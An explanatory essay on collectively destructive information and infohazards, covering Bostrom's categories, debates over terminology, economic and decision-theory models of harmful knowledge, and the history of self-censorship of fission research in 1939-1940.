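# Collectively destructive information: what the concept means and how researchers decide what to publish

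## Who is harmed when information spreads

Collectively destructive information is true information that helps, or at least doesn't harm, the average person who learns it, but leaves the group worse off if many people know it. Instructions for a weapon that anyone could build at home would be an extreme example. Any researcher with a result that others could misuse faces this problem when deciding whether to publish. The term comes from the rationality community, an online circle of writers interested in reasoning and large-scale risks. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also suggested "exfohazard", while many researchers say "infohazard". People still argue over which term to use.

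Collectively destructive information is an exception to the common presumption that knowledge is good and more people should have it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) began from that presumption and remarked how rarely anyone rejects it. Even creationists who want evolution out of schools believe the theory is false, so they don't see themselves as hiding a truth. But people do accept some exceptions, such as keeping certain facts from jurors and having voters cast their ballots in secret.

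Bostrom's general term for the danger behind many of these exceptions is "information hazard", a risk that comes from the actual or possible spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He excluded false information, such as a report that a carcinogenic drug is safe. Such a report can hurt people, but correcting it helps, whereas a dangerous result that is true contains no error to correct. Because the definition covers risks, something can be an information hazard even if it never hurts anyone. A summary of the concept written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends the term "potential information hazard" when nobody can point to a specific reason to expect harm, and advises against applying the label to the whole of biological research.

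The definition is very broad and doesn't determine what should be published. Bostrom said that policy was beyond the scope of his paper, and he did not weigh the harms he listed against the benefits of information. He did say that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information may be so large that society still invests too little in discovering and spreading it.

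### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom sorted hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, because once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows it can be done. Cutting the technical details from a paper therefore removes the data hazard but may leave the idea hazard.

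An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless possible methods and has to search for a good one. Bostrom argued that if defence experts spend all their time discussing viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses deserve a closer look than explosives or chemicals. So the fact that information is already on the internet is a weaker reason to publish it than it sounds. Clumsy attempts to hide an idea can also draw attention to it, because they suggest that the idea is worth having. Bostrom gives the example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considered rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

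### The learner, a rival, or everyone

All of this describes how a hazard spreads, but not who it harms. That matters more when researchers decide whether to keep information secret, and there are three quite different answers.

Sometimes information harms the person who learns it. A spoiler is the standard example of this self-harming information. Bostrom's father used to avoid the news before watching a replay of a football match, but his grandfather, who had seen it live, could never quite keep quiet about the result. The listener would rather not hear such information, so a friend who withholds it is doing the listener a favour.

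Far more often, one party keeps an ordinary secret from another because the other would gain from the information and the keeper would lose. Neither party has to be malicious. Bostrom mentions a job applicant who loses out because a rival knew more.

Yudkowsky's example of information that would harm everyone if it spread is a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from common household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the typical person, who might even profit by using or selling it. But society as a whole would rather nobody knew it than everybody did. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe describe a nearly identical case, which they call "easy nukes". They imagine that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a bomb needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

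Yudkowsky's comparison can be used to test whether information is collectively destructive, by asking a group of people whether they would prefer that nobody or everybody had it. They would disagree about an ordinary secret, because some of them would gain what others lost. But nearly everyone would prefer that nobody knew about the household weapon, including people who would like to be the only one who knows.

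*Can knowledge hurt you?* uses a broader category, which Anders Sandberg calls external information hazards, meaning information that would let someone cause harm more generally. It treats Yudkowsky's "exfohazard" as another name for the same category. On that account, classified military plans and corporate trade secrets belong with a recipe for making antimatter bombs from household objects. This grouping makes sense if the only concern is whether the harm falls on someone other than the knower, but it is a poor guide to what to publish because it puts threats to a company's profits in the same class as dangers to the whole population.

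### Five cases

A trade secret is ordinary sensitive information. If a competitor learns a firm's manufacturing process, the firm loses and the competitor gains, and customers may well gain too if prices fall. Bostrom points out that widespread theft of intellectual property can damage whole sectors, because firms stop paying for research that others will copy. But that harm comes from the practice of stealing, and the process itself would not hurt the public if everyone knew it.

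A patient's medical record is also ordinary sensitive information, and the reason for protecting it is stronger. If it leaks, the harm falls on one identifiable person, who may be embarrassed or lose a job. A stranger who reads the record is not harmed and does not become a danger to the public. The patient's privacy is enough reason to keep the record closed, without a theory of collective harm.

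Evidence of an employer's misconduct is the opposite case from the household weapon. The employer would like nobody to know, while the customers, staff and neighbours affected by the misconduct would mostly like everybody to know. The evidence is an ordinary secret, though the employer may be tempted to call it collectively destructive. Bostrom gives a similar example in which the police learn where a criminal is hiding. This is an information hazard for the criminal, but the arrest may still be a good thing.

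The position of troops is harder to classify because the answer depends on which group is meant. Disclosure could be a disaster for the army and its country, but for both sides taken together it transfers advantage from one to the other. The information also becomes outdated once the troops move. It therefore counts as an ordinary secret, though a very serious one, because "ordinary" describes how the harm is distributed between the groups, not how many people might die.

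Only the recipe for a dangerous pathogen is clearly collectively destructive, because an outbreak would spread beyond one side and could infect the person who started it. Bostrom drew much the same distinction. He put a technology that mainly strengthens a particular enemy under "enemy hazard", and one that a wide range of individuals, groups or states could abuse under "development hazard".

The pathogen case also shows why the decision is hard, because the same knowledge may help somebody design a vaccine. Research whose results can be used for both good and harm is called dual-use research, and *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) counts all of biotechnology as dual-use. Dual use alone does not make a result collectively destructive. Many results in biology could conceivably be misused but still leave the world better off when everyone has them.

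### How everyone can gain and the group still lose

Information could be good for each person and bad for all of them, and economists have a well-understood model of a milder version. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community of identical people who trade claims to next year's corn. Each will have 200 units if the year is good and 80 if it is bad, and everyone puts the chance of a good year at 60%. If one person alone learns for certain that the year will be good, he sells his claim to bad-year corn, which only he knows is worthless, buys good-year corn with the money, and ends up with about 333 units instead of 200. If everyone learns the same fact at once, the price of bad-year corn drops to zero, and each person ends up with the same 200 units they would have had without the information.

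In Hirshleifer's trading model, the knowledge was worth a great deal to one holder and nothing to the community. He found that public knowledge has social value once people can also change what they produce, but that being the only one who knows still pays far better. He thought that reselling the information might pay best of all, if the seller could prove that he had it. Collectively destructive information has negative social value, yet people still have private reasons to acquire it and pass it on.

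Each person who learns the information adds a small chance of misuse, and everyone bears that risk. Economists call a harm that one person's act imposes on others an externality. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows the information has a chance *p* of misusing it, independently of the others. The chance that one person does not misuse it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *N* people does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

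| People who know | Each has a one-in-a-million chance of misuse | Each has half that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |

Halving *p*, the chance that any one person with the information would misuse it, halves the risk when the audience is small but makes almost no difference when ten million people know. Bostrom and van der Merwe make the same point about what they call the apocalyptic residual, the fraction of people who would choose mass destruction out of hatred, delusion, extortion or revenge. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, halving that fraction would not halve the danger, because in many cases one person is enough to cause the destruction.

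Suppose the group has a million members, the information is worth $50 to anyone who learns it, and a misuse would cost every member $100,000. If all of them learn it, each gains $50 and takes on an expected loss of about $63,000. Yet no member does better by being the only one to stay ignorant. When the other 999,999 already know, one person's ignorance lowers the chance of misuse by about one in 2.7 million. That reduction is worth roughly four cents to him, and he gives up $50 for it. It is worth about $37,000 to the whole group, and nearly all of that is an externality, a benefit to other people. Someone sure that he would never misuse the information would not expect even the four-cent benefit.

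The risk grows with time as well as with the number of people who have the information. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* uses a formula of the same form to estimate how long a technical civilisation lasts. If *E* people hold the means of destruction and each has a chance *P* of using it in any year, the civilisation survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). A thousand holders over a century pose the same risk as 100,000 holders over one year. This is a reason to take even a small leak seriously if the information will stay usable for a long time.

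The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and these percentages depend heavily on it, so they are not forecasts. At one in a billion, a million people who know the information produce a risk of 0.1%, while at one in ten thousand, a thousand people produce a risk of 9.5%.

The formula also treats everyone who learns the information as equally likely to misuse it. Suppose instead that one person in a million would certainly misuse it and everyone else never would. If a thousand random people learn it, the chance that the group includes such a person is still about 0.1%, so the change hardly matters for a small audience. But real audiences are not random, and two of the same size can carry very different risks. People who look for a weapon recipe are probably more likely than average to want to use it, and vetted specialists are probably less likely.

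People also differ in their skill and access to materials. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Millions of people know roughly how such a bomb works, but very few could build one, so *N* should count only the people able to act on what they know. The formula also leaves out defences. Some of the people who learn the information may work on vaccines or try to catch attackers, and what they learn could lower the chance of misuse or limit the damage.

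Information can also cause collective harm when nobody misuses it. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which people learn a great deal about their future health from genetic tests, and privacy law bars insurers from seeing the results. People at high risk buy more insurance, premiums rise, people at low risk drop out, and the market may eventually collapse. Each customer had a good reason to take the test, but buyers and sellers might both have been better off if nobody had. Bostrom thought such a complete collapse was unrealistic, because much of the variation in health comes from chance and from causes other than genes.

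## The dispute over the concept

Bostrom's definition covers a football score, a job applicant's advantage and the genome of a lethal virus, and the people who use the word "infohazard" most have never agreed on which of these it should bring to mind. Much of their disagreement is about vocabulary, but Jessica Taylor, a writer in the same online community as Yudkowsky, raised a deeper objection. She argued that true information rarely harms people whose interests agree, so when a group talks a lot about infohazards, some people probably want to keep information from others. If she is right, collectively destructive information may be little more than information that some people want to keep secret.

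### What the word should mean

In July 2022 Yudkowsky proposed keeping "infohazard" for what he considered the stranger case, information that the hearer would rather not hear, such as the ending of a half-read novel. The DNA sequence of smallpox would not qualify, because although Yudkowsky would much rather nobody knew it, he didn't expect reading it to affect his own mind.

He wanted a separate word for collectively destructive information. "Infohazard" had acquired mystical connotations from its use for ideas that supposedly hurt whoever hears them, and he didn't want to attach those to the more mundane claim that a piece of information is bad for society. He preferred "sociohazard" to "malinfo", then liked a commenter's "outfohazard" even more, but settled on "exfohazard" because his mind kept changing "outfohazard" to that.

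Yudkowsky had earlier defined "infohazard" differently. In a comment on Taylor's essay, published on 2 December 2021, he wrote that English already has a word, "secret", for what one person would rather another didn't know. He wanted the technical term for rarer cases, in which a true fact harms the person who learns it or a group's shared knowledge harms the group. A participant in the later discussion of "exfohazard" quoted the comment as his. Both his scheme and the 2022 proposal excluded ordinary secrets, but the smallpox sequence was an infohazard only under his.

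Many of the replies in 2022 said that "infohazard" already had a meaning. One commenter called Bostrom's paper the "Schelling point" for it, meaning the choice people converge on when they can't confer, and thought a new definition would only confuse everyone. The same commenter mostly heard the word used in the smallpox sense. Another participant pointed out that these two claims don't fit together well. If Bostrom's paper settles the meaning, the word also covers the job applicant who lost out to a better-informed rival. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* reads the definition just as broadly. It says that using the word only for information that hurts the knower is a misuse. In the discussion below it, the writer added that Bostrom's "harm" need not mean net harm, so information could be an infohazard even if publishing it did far more good than damage. The commenter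 who defended Bostrom's usage replied that the breadth causes no trouble in practice, because listeners can tell from the context which harm a speaker means.

Another commenter agreed that the two ideas needed two words but wanted to swap them. The commenter argued that the collective sense should keep "infohazard" because it comes up more often and matters more, and that "cognitohazard" could name information that harms the person who knows it. The commenter also thought this would be easier to achieve, since Yudkowsky had more influence over the people who used the personal sense than over everyone else.

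"Cognitohazard" comes from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction site about dangerous anomalies, and other participants thought the personal sense of "infohazard" had also spread from fiction. One of them guessed that it would be even harder to get novelists to change their terminology than scholars. In an earlier attempt to sort out the names, a writer had proposed "memetic hazard" for information that harms the knower, then switched to "cognitohazard" almost at once when a reader objected that "memetic hazard" better suited ideas that mutate as they spread. A third participant complained that "memetic hazard" already had an established meaning, and compared the likely result to the Council of Europe, the European Council and the Council of the European Union, three different bodies.

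One commenter also objected to calling information a hazard when it does not harm the person who hears it. If plutocrats who wanted to keep most people poor began calling money a "finance-hazard", the commenter wrote, it would be an obvious attempt at manipulation. A separate comment warned that a broad definition of "infohazard" would help people hide their own misdeeds. Others asked why anyone needed jargon, given that "harmful info" is no longer than "infohazard" and everyone understands it.

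Yudkowsky's proposal has had little effect on how people talk. Two weeks later, the AI safety company Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which used "infohazard" in the collective sense, for information such as results that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The post thanked Yudkowsky among others for feedback. Almost six months after the proposal, a commenter reported still mostly hearing the old usage. The EA Forum's *Information hazard*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, also keeps Bostrom's broad meaning. "Exfohazard" does have some regular users, though *Can knowledge hurt you?* extends it to trade secrets.

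A later complaint was that Bostrom's definition covers only true information, while people often withhold ideas that they haven't checked and that are probably wrong. *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* (January 2023) suggests calling these "infohazardous if true". Its typical case is an untested insight into how to build a dangerous technology. Someone with such an idea can keep quiet without deciding whether it is right, because there is little reason to spread it if it is wrong and a strong reason not to if it is right. But onlookers who hear "infohazard" conclude that the person believes the idea, or that the idea works. The suggested phrase prevents that mistake, although a commenter noted that false ideas can do harm too, as when the imagined Northwest Passage drew repeated expeditions into the Arctic.

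The participants in these exchanges agreed about the smallpox sequence and the spoiler but disagreed about which of them the term should describe. The most useful advice came from a commenter who recommended dropping the term in any concrete case and explaining why the information is dangerous and to whom.

### Taylor's argument that the word signals conflict

Taylor drew on the distinction between "mistake theory", which attributes disagreement to errors that better reasoning could fix, and "conflict theory", which attributes it to clashing interests. She argued that cases of harmful information are easy to invent when people want different things and hard to invent when they want the same thing. By her argument, the more important a community finds the concept of an infohazard, the stronger the evidence that its members' interests conflict.

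Taylor illustrated the easy cases with an example from the strategy game StarCraft. Alice is massing one type of unit, and if Bob finds out, he can prepare for the attack. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, anything that helps Bob, including knowledge, hurts Alice. Taylor found it odd to call this a hazard, since Alice simply wants to keep an advantage.

To see how common such cases are, she labelled each of the 33 types of hazard in Bostrom's paper by the situation he used to explain it.

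| Taylor's label | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguously adversarial | 12 | Data, idea and attention hazards; a better-informed enemy; stolen intellectual property |
| Includes adversarial situations | 5 | A robot programmed to launch missiles in some circumstances |
| Ambiguously adversarial | 2 | The temptation to watch too much television |
| Interests differ significantly | 2 | Individual biases that happen to help society |
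| Mostly departures from ideal rationality | 12 | Spoilers, disappointment, bias in experiments that aren't double-blind |

Taylor didn't rely heavily on the count, since Bostrom's examples may not be representative. A bigger weakness for the question of collective harm is that the count groups one attacker against a whole population with two firms competing for customers. The 12 adversarial types include data, idea and attention hazards, the headings under which Bostrom put pathogen sequences and bomb designs, because he explained each of them with somebody who wants to do damage. "Adversarial" is a fair description, but competing firms want opposite things, while almost everyone is on the same side against the attacker, including most of the people who might learn the information.

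Some collective harm can also occur without an adversary. *Can knowledge hurt you?* allows for damage through incompetence as well as malice, and a laboratory worker who is careless with a dangerous pathogen may have the same goals as everyone else.

Taylor's essay is more persuasive about self-harming information. People who withhold a fact for someone else's good must have learned it first, and she had rarely if ever heard one of them regret learning it. She inferred that they often hold others to a different standard from themselves and see them as weaker and more in need of protection. The closest corporate example she knew was a large technology company that forbade its engineers to read the GDPR, the European privacy law, and had lawyers give them guidelines instead. The company could not follow the law literally and still provide its service. Keeping the engineers ignorant let it claim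 that it wasn't knowingly breaking the law, so this protected the company from prosecutors more than it protected the engineers.

That argument doesn't transfer directly to collectively destructive information. A biologist might keep a virus sequence to herself because she thinks it is safer for fewer people to have it, even if she doesn't think her colleagues are too fragile to read it. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal made a version of the argument that does apply to her. If every extra holder adds risk, she adds some too, so to be consistent she should avoid learning such things herself. Otherwise she may be rationalising a monopoly. Needing the sequence for vaccine work would be a much better answer to this objection than curiosity.

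### Why an ideal agent cannot expect to lose by learning

Taylor's claim that harmless learning is the normal case rests on a standard result in decision theory. The result concerns an agent who is unsure which state of the world is real, gives each state *w* a probability P(*w*), and gets utility u(*w*, *a*) from taking action *a* in that state. The agent may learn a fact *o* before acting. The proof goes as follows.

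1. Without the fact, an action is worth its average over the states, EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) × u(*w*, *a*). The agent takes the action with the highest average. Call that action *b*.
2. After learning *o*, the agent replaces each P(*w*) with P(*w* given *o*), the probability of the state in light of the fact. Each action now has a new average, EU(*a* given *o*), and the agent takes whichever action is now best.
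3. Action *b* is still available. The new choice is therefore worth at least EU(*b* given *o*), whatever the fact turns out to be.
4. Before learning anything, the agent can average over the facts that might emerge, weighting each by its probability. The expected value of acting with the fact is at least Σ P(*o*) × EU(*b* given *o*).
5. That sum equals EU(*b*), because the revised probabilities, averaged over all the possible facts, give back the original ones. So the agent expects to do at least as well with the fact as without it.

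Suppose a person must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying it is worth 8 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Without a forecast, carrying it is the better choice, because leaving it at home is worth only 7 on average. With a perfect forecast, the person leaves it at home on the 70% of days that are dry and carries it on the rest, and the average rises to 9.4. A forecast that never changed the decision would neither help nor harm the person.

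The theorem is about expected utility, so learning a true fact can still lead to a bad outcome. A patient may correctly learn that a drug helps nine people in ten, take it, and not be helped. One of the theorem's assumptions, which real cases often break, is that utility depends on the state and the action but not on what the agent knows. This excludes spoilers, because a reader's enjoyment of suspense depends on not knowing what happens. Such a reader isn't being irrational, though Taylor classed spoilers as departures from the standard theory of rational choice.

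The theorem also assumes that learning the fact changes nothing outside the agent's head. Taylor noticed that this assumption fails in Bostrom's example of regimes that persecute people for knowing too much. The harm comes from the regime discovering that they have the knowledge, not from the knowledge itself.

### One goal and two coffee shops

With several agents, the second assumption fails very often, because people respond to what others know. Taylor therefore tried to construct an example in which people who share a goal are all worse off for learning something. Alice and Bob want to meet for coffee but can't communicate beforehand. They know of only one nearby shop, Carol's, so both go there. Then Derek puts up a billboard for his own shop, which is about as good. Now each has to guess where the other will go, and if both choose at random, they miss each other half the time.

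She had doubts about her example. If Derek's shop is much better, Alice and Bob both go there and the billboard has helped them. If it is much worse, they ignore the billboard. The billboard does harm only when the shops are about equally good, and Derek would have to know that they were to decide against advertising. Even then, if Alice and Bob already knew that his shop existed, they might infer from his silence that it was about as good, because he would have advertised in any other case. She concluded that harmful information among cooperating agents is an edge case, but added that others might be better at finding examples.

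The coffee shop example is also limited because Alice and Bob's trouble comes from having no rule for choosing a shop. If they had agreed long ago always to meet at the older one, the billboard would have no effect.

### Two farmers and one harvest

Economists had had a stronger example for fifty years. When everyone in Hirshleifer's trading model owns the same claims to next year's corn, public news about the harvest has no value but does no harm. Hirshleifer then considered people who own different claims. Some hold mostly claims to corn in a good year, and others mostly claims to corn in a bad year. An announcement before the market opens enriches one group at the other's expense, and nobody knows beforehand which group will gain. This adds to the risk everyone already faces from the weather. Hirshleifer found that a community of risk-averse people, who prefer a sure amount to a gamble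 with the same average, would pay a knowledgeable outsider to say nothing until they had traded.

An invented example shows how large the loss can be. Two farmers, Ruth and Tom, know that one of them will get a whole harvest of 100 sacks and the other will get nothing, with equal chances. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they get, so the first few sacks matter far more than the last few. If they sign a contract to split the harvest equally, each is sure to get 50 sacks, which gives a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

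Now suppose that an outsider announces the winner before they sign. The winner no longer has any reason to share and keeps all 100 sacks, for a utility of 10, while the loser has 0. If the farmers know the announcement is coming, each has an expected utility of 5, the same as from a guaranteed 25 sacks. The announcement is therefore as bad for each of them as losing half of a secure 50 sacks. Together they would give up as much as 50 sacks, half the harvest, to keep the outsider quiet. The harvest is the same size after the announcement, but the farmers can no longer insure against the loss because they already know who will bear it.

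Yet each of them would like to know first. Suppose Ruth finds out who will win, and Tom doesn't suspect it. If she is going to win, she declines the contract and gets 10. If she is going to lose, she signs and gets 7.07. Her average rises to 8.54, and Tom's falls.

| Who knows the winner before signing | Ruth expects | Tom expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Only Ruth | 8.54 | 3.54 |
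| Only Tom | 3.54 | 8.54 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

Ruth gains by looking whether or not Tom does. If he hasn't looked, she goes from 7.07 to 8.54, and if he has, she goes from 3.54 to 5. The same is true for Tom, so both look and end up with 5 instead of 7.07. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if neither had made it.

None of this contradicts the theorem. As long as Tom's knowledge stays fixed, learning the winner never makes Ruth worse off in expectation. She loses when Tom learns it, because he may then refuse a contract he would otherwise have signed. A public announcement informs them both, and each loses more from the other's knowledge than they gain from their own.

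Advance knowledge can also have uses that this example leaves out. Hirshleifer pointed out that when people can change what they produce, the gain from better planning has to be weighed against the extra risk. If the announcement came before Ruth and Tom could sign, the harvest would have to double to 200 sacks to leave them as well off as they were with insurance and no news. People who cared less about risk would need a smaller gain, and people indifferent to risk would lose nothing from the announcement.

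### Escaping the loss by committing early

Ruth and Tom can avoid this by signing before anyone knows who will win. Each then has 50 sacks whatever the result, and the announcement can't hurt them. Hirshleifer thought it more realistic for trade to come before news, because people trade and produce information continuously. Once people have traded to the position they want, they have no reason to seek or suppress neutral news.

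The remedy depends on timing and enforcement. A person has her genes before she can buy any insurance, so she can't sign first in the sense that Ruth and Tom can. A contract also doesn't help if the winner can back out of it after the announcement.

Some agents might share without a court to enforce the agreement. In a follow-up under Taylor's essay, a commenter, presumably Yudkowsky again, claimed that harmful knowledge of this sort exists only among "causal decision theorists, humans, and other such weird creatures". A causal decision theorist judges each act by what it will cause from that moment on. Once she learns that she has won, she sees that sharing would only leave her with fewer sacks, so she keeps them all. Another kind of agent might follow whatever rule it would have agreed to before the result was known. Two such agents, each sure that the other was the same, would share the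 harvest even after the announcement, and each would still expect 7.07.

The follow-up's example was a world of wizards who could all turn ordinary objects into antimatter if they knew how. Commitment helps much less in that world. Nearly every wizard might sincerely promise never to do it, but one who wanted to destroy everything would refuse or break the promise, and an honest one might still have an accident. The claim about weird creatures therefore applies far better to the farmers than to a weapon.

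### Whether collective harm is a separate category

The farmers' case fits the definition of collectively destructive information exactly. Each farmer gains by learning who wins, but both lose when both know. Neither wants to hurt the other or makes a mistake in reasoning. Taylor could fairly reply that their interests conflict, since each would like all the corn, and she accepted that games that mix cooperation and rivalry might contain harmful information. But she advised working out who loses when information stays hidden, and before the draw, nobody does. Ruth and Tom would both vote not to reveal the winner, and neither is hiding anything from the other.

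In the case of the household weapon, the few people who would use it do lose when the method is withheld. The method could therefore be called a secret that everyone else keeps from them, but it differs from a firm's secret manufacturing process. A firm knows roughly who its competitors are, so it can share the process with its own staff. Nobody can identify in advance the people who would use a household weapon, so keeping the method from them means keeping it from almost everyone, including many who would never misuse it and might benefit from having it.

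One contributor to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that academics are often secretive, but usually for selfish reasons that their shared ideals condemn. Talk of infohazards seemed to introduce a new motive, that a researcher might hide a fact about nature out of impartial concern for humankind. Taylor's account explains why an outsider should be suspicious of anyone who claims that motive, but it doesn't show that the motive is always insincere or that the harm is imaginary.

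The harm has to count as harm by the group's own values. A commenter on Taylor's essay proposed a fact about reproduction as an infohazard for the Puritans of colonial Massachusetts. According to the commenter, the Puritans believed that a woman had to have an orgasm to conceive, and they might have cared less about women's pleasure if they had learned otherwise. The reply was that this didn't qualify, because if the Puritans valued pleasure for its own sake, they could go on pursuing it after learning the truth, and if they didn't, they would lose nothing they cared about and only an outside observer would be unhappy with the result.

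Collective harm is therefore a distinct category, identified by Yudkowsky's comparison of nobody knowing with everybody knowing. Such harm can involve conflict, as it does in the weapon case. A researcher who puts a result in this category is claiming that nearly everyone would prefer that nobody knew it, and is wrong if a large part of the public would be better off with the result published.

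## The case for withholding by default

When a result is ready to publish, its author can rarely tell whether it is collectively destructive. People who favour withholding by default treat that uncertainty as a reason not to publish, since a researcher can still release a withheld result later but cannot undo publication. The dangerous uses of an idea may also take years to appear, and a delay gives people time to look for them. On this view, researchers should publish only when they have a good reason to.

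Physicists tried withholding results in 1939 and 1940, after the discovery of uranium fission made an atomic bomb look possible. They nearly reached an international agreement but failed, and later succeeded within the United States.

### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard worried about his idea of a nuclear chain reaction for years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. The historian Spencer Weart pieced together Szilard's campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also believed science would go wrong without open criticism.

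Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, and nobody had yet counted them. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a danger he considered unlikely and Szilard by assuming the danger was real and preparing for it.

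In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, saying he might cable later to propose secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing. Szilard and another physicist, Edward Teller, persuaded Fermi to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the group's papers.

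At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing until everyone was sure the papers were harmless. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists backed the plan, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

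Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle, and he could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and then the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and he believed that the Americans had already told the press. Weart considers this a misunderstanding, because the press release concerned a side effect too weak to sustain a chain reaction. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, Smyth instead attributes the refusal to a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

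On 22 April 1939 the French team published its estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Three scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and in Britain the physicist George Thomson warned his government. Weart traces official research programmes in both countries to the French results. If Joliot had decided in May to stop publishing, it would have made no difference.

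### What the physicists kept back

When war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists mostly carried on, and the government committee responsible for uranium left the decision to them. Szilard saw that secrecy would hurt young physicists the most, because they needed publications to build their reputations, and he suggested paying them extra. Over the following months he and others kept several papers from being published, as Weart recounts. The last case in the table comes from *Secrets*, Jeremy Bernstein's review of a history of nuclear secrecy.

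| Work | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's reactor calculations | February 1940 | Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to delay his own paper |
| Herbert Anderson's doctoral thesis on uranium | April 1940 | Szilard persuaded him to hold it back when it was already in proof |
| Anderson and Fermi's measurement of carbon | Spring 1940 | A senior colleague asked Fermi to keep it secret, over Fermi's objections |
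| Louis Turner's paper predicting what became plutonium | May 1940 | Szilard persuaded Turner to delay it |
| Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's discovery of neptunium | June 1940 | The *Physical Review* printed it |
| Two letters on the discovery of plutonium | After December 1940 | The authors submitted them, but they stayed out of print until after the war |

The carbon measurement probably mattered most. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and carbon seemed the only practical candidate. Fermi and Anderson found that it absorbs very few. German scientists made their own measurements later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He was right to say only "conceivably",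 since a working reactor is still a long way from a bomb. The secrecy also misled allies, as French physicists who escaped to England had settled on deuterium too, and the British followed them.

The general idea of a reactor was much harder to contain. By February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each worked out that a reactor would run if someone could find the right material. Weart believes Szilard's calculations might still have encouraged reactor work in several countries, but they contained less that was new to a German physicist than the carbon figure did. In Bostrom's terms, the physicists contained the data hazard of the carbon figure but could do little about the idea hazard of the reactor itself.

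Turner's paper is good evidence that authors can't foresee how others will use their work. He was writing about atomic energy and didn't realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. McMillan and Abelson published the first step of that route because they hadn't connected their work with fission. Authors can't withhold a paper over a danger they haven't noticed, so stopping their neptunium paper would have taken either a rule for the whole field or a reviewer who knew about Turner's prediction.

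Protests about that paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win support for such a review. He asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which would clear the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a few researchers. Journals would eventually publish the withheld papers, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The United States was not yet at war, and its government had no part in the arrangement.

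### Flerov and the empty journals

The absence of published fission research itself revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched the journals for new work on fission and found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, he concluded that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

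The letter's effect is unclear. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, Stalin may never have seen it, and Flerov had other reasons for concern. He had already pressed for the stalled Soviet work to resume and had sent pages of calculations to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov. In 1943 the authorities released him from war service to work on nuclear research.

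Flerov could infer from the silence that other countries were working on a bomb, but not what the carbon figure was. The silence was revealing because physicists had stopped publishing on one subject at about the same time. A group that withholds nearly all its work reveals less about any particular project, which is an argument for making secrecy the default rather than an exception for the most dangerous papers.

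Withholding can also last longer than intended. In the 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Katja Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, what Szilard had achieved. He replied that the self-censorship campaign had failed but had led to the first serious security review of physics papers. The government and then the army took over this system. The people who set it up thought the secrecy would be temporary, but much of it became permanent.

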